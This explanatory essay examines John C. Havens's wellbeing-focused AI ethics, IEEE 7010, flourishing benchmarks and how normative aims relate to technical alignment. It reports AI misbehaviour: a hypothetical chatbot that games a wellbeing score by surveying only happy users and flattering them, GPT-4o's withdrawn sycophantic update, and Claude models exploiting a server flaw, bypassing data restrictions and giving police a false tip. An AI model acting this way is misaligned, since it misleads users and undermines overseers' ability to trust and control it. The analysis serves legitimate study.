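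Havens described his own safeguard in *Ethically Aligned Design & Applied AI Ethics with John C. Havens*, a 2020 episode of the Radical AI podcast. He is "always asking who is not part of the conversation yet", and whether those who have joined are being heard. Somebody who is shy, or who doesn't speak English well, can attend every meeting of a standards group without influencing it. In the fleet example, asking who is missing should lead the company to talk to the bus drivers before launch, when it could still plan retraining or slow the rollout.

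He learned this partly from a mistake. About a hundred people, mostly from North America, Britain and the European Union, wrote the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016. IEEE published it as a request for comments, and members in China, Japan and South Korea replied that it felt "very Western". Havens invited the critics to join, and IEEE created a committee on classical ethics that covered Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu thought. Still, a committee added later to write a chapter has less influence than people who help choose the questions at the start.

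Ubuntu is a philosophical tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up as "I am because we are". The University of Twente explains it as the view that people exist through their connections to others. Havens told Byford it means that his own wellbeing doesn't begin until the other person's does, though he admits he doesn't do it justice. He likes Ubuntu as an answer to American individualism.

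The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI ethics often list a technology's harms, bring in Ubuntu as a source of care and solidarity, and never show how it would change a decision. Havens's remarks to Byford are open to the same criticism.

It could change the decision about the fleet, though. An average treats the drivers' loss and the passengers' gain as separate quantities that can cancel out. If people's wellbeing depends on one another's, the passengers are also harmed when their neighbours lose their livelihoods. The company would also have a reason to measure relationships, such as whether an elderly passenger misses a bus driver who knew her, and to let residents discuss the results together before anyone decides. Other readings of Ubuntu are possible, and people who live by it should have more say in how to interpret it than a taxi company.

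### Has it worked anywhere?

Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were no case studies of IEEE 7010 yet, and illustrated the standard with hypothetical ones. IEEE (2020) lists it as active but shows no current projects for the group that wrote it. IEEE retires standards that nobody revises within ten years, so IEEE 7010 would need a revision by about 2030 to stay active. None of these sources identifies a company that has completed the procedure and shown that people were better off as a result.

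There is some evidence about parts of the method. *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024) describes a system that Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands used to track the wellbeing of its students and staff during the Covid-19 pandemic. The project involved 20,311 people in seven studies over two years. Participants helped design the questions, and the university used the answers to decide what to do. This is much as IEEE 7010 recommends, although van der Maden doesn't present the project as a trial of the standard. In one experiment with 1,719 people, a questionnaire written for the university compared favourably with a general one and with one designed for the field. This supports adapting indicators to the setting, but the experiment compared questionnaires, not people with and without the system, so it doesn't show how much the system improved anyone's life. Van der Maden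 also lists the lack of trials in industry as a limitation.

Large platforms had tried something cruder. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) describes how YouTube began using measures of viewers' satisfaction around 2015 and how Facebook adopted wellbeing metrics in 2017. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook also began to favour posts that drew comments and reshares, which it treated as signs of meaningful contact between people. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's researchers had warned that this rewarded outrage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

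These cases show that a company can put a wellbeing measure into a working product and give up some attention for it. They also show why the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether the measure is good.

### Newer measures

IEEE has since started the *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* to continue the work of IEEE 7010 with indicators, practical guides and possible additions to the standard. It invites people to join pilot projects but doesn't report results from any. It also treats social institutions and ecosystems as part of what AI should sustain, which is a wider scope than the standard's title suggests.

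Other researchers test the AI model instead of the society around it. In October 2025 the MIT Media Lab brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. According to the lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, the experts identified 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, and wrote scenarios that distinguish appropriate from inappropriate behaviour by a model. The scenarios cover reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. A tester could use a scenario to check whether a chatbot helps a student solve a problem or just gives the answer.

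The Flourishing AI Benchmark, also from 2025, scores models' answers in seven areas, including relationships, health and faith. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a weak area lowers the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90 and 10 in two areas have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

Engineers can use tests like these much more easily than IEEE 7010, because they can run them before release, repeat them after every change and be fairly sure that the model caused the result. But the tests measure what a model does in a conversation, and a good answer may not make anyone's life better. They also wouldn't detect the loss of a bus driver's job or the water a data centre uses, so a developer would need evidence from both the tests and IEEE 7010.

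The most ambitious recent proposal, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen's *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), is closer to IEEE 7010. It divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Two of the researchers work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the third at WTW, a consulting and insurance company. They think surveys alone are too slow for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they would add data such as health records and sickness absence. They warn that such data can be ambiguous. Employees may use a counselling service more because they are more distressed, or because the service has become easier to reach.

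Ruan and colleagues' main measure, Return on Flourishing, is the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested. As printed, the formula subtracts the earlier level from the later one, which would credit the taxi fleet with preventing 20 injuries. They rightly say elsewhere in the paper that the later level should be compared with what would have happened otherwise, which gives about 10. A ratio also favours cheap projects. One that costs $1,000 and adds 1 unit of flourishing scores twice as high as one that costs $1 million and adds 500, even though a city with the money would usually prefer the second.

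The rules they add are more valuable than the formula. Under them, a company should expand an AI system only if the overall return is positive, no dimension of flourishing falls below an agreed minimum, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result survives reasonable changes to the weights and methods, and no feasible alternative does better. The fleet could have a positive overall return and still fail because of its effect on the drivers. It might also fail on emissions if the city had set a limit. These rules address the averaging problem directly and make the decision depend somewhat less on the weights, though people still have to agree on what counts as unacceptable. Ruan and colleagues want workers, other affected groups and regulators to set the thresholds with the company.

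They illustrate the rules with an imaginary firm that brings generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the system, perhaps by guaranteeing jobs or sharing the gains through better pay, and then measure again. The lawyer who asked Havens whether to replace his ten associates with software faced a similar choice, and the rules give him a more definite answer than Havens could. But nobody has tested the framework in a real workplace, and using it would be voluntary, as with IEEE 7010.

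## How does his view differ from technical alignment?

Havens works almost entirely on what an AI system should aim at. Technical alignment is research on how to make a system reliably pursue the goals its designers or users intend, even in situations they didn't foresee. Anyone who builds an AI system has to deal with both problems. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, makes a similar division in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He calls the choice of aim the "normative" part of alignment and the rest the "technical" part.

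Ana, an invented student who has just moved to a new city, spends every evening talking to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. She has asked it to keep talking until she falls asleep. If the company wants her to keep paying, and the chatbot flatters her until one in the morning so that she does, the chatbot is reliable and the problem is the company's aim. If the company sincerely wants Ana to make friends, but the chatbot learned to flatter her because it was trained on conversations that users rated highly, the problem is the training, and Ana loses just as much sleep.

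### Six possible aims

Gabriel compares six things an AI system could align with. For Ana they lead to quite different evenings.

| Aim | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Talks until she falls asleep, because she asked it to |
| Expressed intentions | Works out that she wants to be less lonely, and mentions the classmates who invited her out |
| Revealed preferences | Detects that she stays longest when it flatters her, and flatters her more |
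| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and knew how the habit would affect her |
| Interests or wellbeing | Encourages her to go out and says goodnight at eleven, even if she would rather stay |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, so it also refuses to help her spread a rumour about a classmate |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the first four. A system that follows instructions literally can miss their point. For example, researchers trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game, and it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. People can intend harm. Their behaviour reflects addiction and ignorance as well as what they want. Even a rational, well-informed person can want to hurt herself or somebody else.

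Havens wants AI to promote wellbeing, a goal that Gabriel thinks has real advantages. People disagree about the details of a good life, but most accept that it includes health, security and relationships. A system that served people's interests also wouldn't help them harm themselves. But something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. Ana might gain by copying a classmate's essay, but the chatbot still shouldn't help her. The goal of wellbeing also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, whether people not yet born count, or whether nature matters for its own sake. Havens thinks the Earth has claims of its own, so his full position includes some of what Gabriel calls values.

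Gabriel doubts that engineers can first make AI systems reliable and later give them whatever aim society chooses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, suits aims that call for as much of something as possible. It suits rights less well, because a right rules out some actions however much good they would do. This is awkward for Havens, because a wellbeing score is easy to turn into a reward, but the minimum standards that would protect a bus driver or an aquifer are harder to train into a system.

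### The Asilomar principles

When Conn asked Havens about the Asilomar principles in 2017, he mostly asked what their words meant. He wanted "safety" to include emotional safety and the safety of people's data. For instance, someone who checks Facebook in virtual reality might find the posts depressing, depending on what the company's algorithms show and when. He thought developers who asked about these things would also discover better products.

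The wider definition includes harms that a crash test would miss. It also makes "safe" less informative, because a company could improve a product's privacy settings but not its brakes and still announce that the product was safer.

Havens's favourite words in the safety principle were "and verifiably so", and his point about checklists came from them. He would have deleted the words that follow, "where applicable and feasible", because any company could use them to excuse itself. He is right about the loophole, but the words also reflect a real limit on what can be verified. An inspector can check whether a car stores data about its driver's eyes, but nobody can test a large language model on every conversation it might have. Without the qualification, the principle would either forbid such models or encourage companies to claim a certainty they don't have.

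Havens said the principle of shared benefit is "purely aspirational" as long as GDP drives what companies make. Under another principle, people should develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". Havens asked whose ideals these were. He suggested starting from established human rights documents, which people can point to even if they don't agree with every line.

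Gabriel also takes human rights seriously as a starting point, because people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found reasons to support them. But he notes that rights against being harmed, which have the widest support, give the least guidance, while rights to things like health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights law is also mainly meant to govern how states treat individuals. It would help a company rule out a chatbot that threatened Ana, but it wouldn't help much in deciding when the chatbot should tell her to go to bed.

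Havens told Conn that "superintelligence" usually implies sentience, which is related to his dislike of the word "intelligence". Alignment researchers don't need that assumption, since a system that plans well could do damage without feeling anything. Havens prefers to discuss systems that already exist. In 2019 he told Byford that people's lack of access to their own data should come before any debate about rights for robots. Putting data access before robot rights is reasonable, but it doesn't justify postponing work on reliability, which existing systems need too.

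### "How will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?"

Havens has asked this question since *Heartificial Intelligence*, and the H(app)athon Project gave him a practical way to approach it. He and the psychologist Margaret Kern created a survey of twelve values, including family, work, nature and spirituality. The H(app)athon Project (2014) launched a version in which people answered two short surveys a day for two weeks, then received a "Personal Happiness Indicator" score and a suggestion of where to volunteer.

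In a three-week experiment, fifty people rated how important each value was to them from 1 to 10, and at the end of each day they rated how closely they had lived by it. In his Atlanta keynote, Havens gave the hypothetical example of someone who rates nature 9 in importance but whose daily ratings for living by it average only 3 over the 21 days.

An average of 3 over 21 days could come from scoring 3 every day, or from six whole days outdoors, one walk, and two weeks inside. The gap between 9 and 3 is also hard to interpret because it compares importance with time. A short walk each morning may be all the nature someone wants, and nobody can spend all day on each of twelve values. Havens (2017) allows for some of this in *The Fleeting Opportunity to Create our Values by Design*, where he tells readers who find a gap that they can change how they spend their time or change the rating.

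He also claims that people's wellbeing falls when they don't live by their values. The experiment could have tested this, but Havens and Kern don't seem to have published a comparison of participants' wellbeing before and after. The chart in the 2017 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine compares importance with time spent, so it doesn't show whether anyone became happier. Its caption describes one sample individual, although the text says it shows data from all fifty participants.

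Still, the survey illustrates a problem for software that learns values from behaviour. A system that only tracked the person in Havens's example might conclude that she doesn't care much about nature, when she may just have an office job or live an hour from the nearest park. Researchers call this "degeneracy". Many sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind may not show which set is right.

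Havens tells a story about consent that also shows why clicks can be poor evidence of what people want. A company once offered free Wi-Fi in London under terms that included handing over one's first-born child. He says 60 people out of about 600 accepted, though press reports at the time put the number at six. Software that took their clicks at face value would infer that they preferred free Wi-Fi to keeping their children. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of a more ordinary version of this mistake, since people often click on things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

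Asking people is better, but it depends on what one asks. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, leaving out criteria that are just a means to something else. A researcher can then ask Ana about a choice she based on her values, which should reveal more than a score of 9 for "family". People's answers can also be wrong. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little all their lives may come to expect little, so someone who has always been lonely might not ask for friends.

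### Who gets to say?

Havens has another objection to inference, which would hold even if the software were accurate. He imagines an app that tells a teenager's classmates he is gay. If the teenager denies it, they might answer that the app is 99 percent accurate and he must be lying.

They would be misreading the figure. Suppose 5 percent of people are gay and the app is right about 99 percent of them and 99 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 495 of the 500 who are gay and wrongly label 95 of the other 9,500 as gay. About one in six of the people it labeled gay would not be. But Havens's main point is that even a correct guess would take away the boy's decision about whether and when to tell people. He wants to replace the question "What do you have to hide?" with "What is ours to reveal?"

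This is what he means by data agency. He told Byford that people should have their own terms and conditions, perhaps set through about ten menus, and that software would present those terms to companies automatically. An "algorithmic agent" would act rather like a lawyer and alert its owner when a company asked for something unusual. He cites Estonia as a model. He says a doctor there who wants someone's data has to ask, and the person can refuse.

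He still supports tracking. Messiah University's *Hacking H(app)iness*, a profile of Havens as a former student, says he recommended using phones and Fitbits to record things like heart rate and emotions. People would see the data themselves and decide what it meant. But control over data would only partly solve Ana's problem, because the chatbot could still flatter her until one in the morning even if she forbade the company to store their conversations.

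### When the score rises and the users don't

Suppose the company now adopts Havens's aim. It has the chatbot ask users to rate how their lives are going from 0 to 10, and trains it to raise the average rating.

At first the chatbot asks ten users. Five say 8 and five say 4, so the average is 6. During training, it happens to get higher scores when it asks only after cheerful conversations, so it learns to do that and stops asking three of the five unhappy users. Meanwhile the late nights make everyone half a point worse off. The company now hears from five people at 7.5 and two at 3.5, so its average rises to about 6.4 without anyone lying, while the true average for all ten falls to 5.5.

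This is an example of Goodhart's law. The chatbot doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the number. Flattery can also raise it by lifting people's mood just before they answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

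A better measure would help. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* treats any measure of wellbeing as an approximation, and suggests that language models could interview people about how a product affects them. But if Ana's chatbot conducted the interview, it could learn to steer her answers. The company would do better to have someone else survey everyone who had started using the product, including those who had since stopped, and to keep the results out of training.

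Alignment researchers have a similar problem with their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing given a specific input, and acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Gabriel mentions one technical idea that might reduce the damage. A system could treat a top tier of good actions as equally acceptable instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It would then have less reason to seek out the extreme cases where a measure is most likely to be misleading.

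### A good aim is not enough

An alignment researcher could therefore object that Havens has left out the hard part. Even if a company chooses an excellent aim, writes it down and measures it, a capable system may still do something else.

Recent evidence supports this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on the data it could access. In one case, reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case.

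Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, so they are weak evidence that a model would pursue a harmful goal of its own. But they show that a developer's intentions don't reliably control what a model does. The kind of measurement Havens favours probably wouldn't have caught them, because one false tip doesn't change how safe a city's residents feel. Anthropic found them by examining what its models had done.

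Havens has a good reply, which is that reliability doesn't fix a bad aim. The chatbot that keeps Ana paying could pass every test of whether it does what the company wants. Someone would have to look at what happens to Ana to find the harm. Even then, her lost sleep wouldn't show whether the company had chosen the wrong aim or trained the chatbot badly, and these problems need different fixes. The company would have to examine both her life and what it had rewarded the chatbot for doing.

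Schiff and colleagues, including Havens, also argue against relying on technical fixes alone. Engineers may follow a design process that is supposed to produce ethical results without checking whether it did. Treating the problem as technical also puts too much responsibility on engineers and too little on the company. In Ana's case, an engineer could make the chatbot less flattering, but only the executives could decide to accept fewer subscriptions. Schiff and colleagues agree that technical work is necessary, so their argument is compatible with alignment research.

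VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to companion chatbots. They think these chatbots may relieve loneliness for a while but probably damage people's flourishing in the long run, by taking time from face-to-face contact and creating unrealistic expectations of friends and partners. They cite a study in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. They would discontinue most or all of these products, which goes further than making them reliable or adjusting their tone. Their argument about long-term harm is plausible, but they present it as likely, not proven, and call for randomised trials of AI products.

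AI companies have started to write users' wellbeing into the rules for their models. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec telling its models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage emotional reliance. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. On paper, both companies have accepted part of what Havens wants, at least for users.

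A company could test whether such rules work. It could randomly give new users who agreed to take part either a chatbot that follows the rules or one that doesn't, and survey both groups six months later. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend a questionnaire with two questions on each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. If the group whose chatbot followed the rules saw more of their friends and rated their lives higher, the company would have good evidence that the rules helped.
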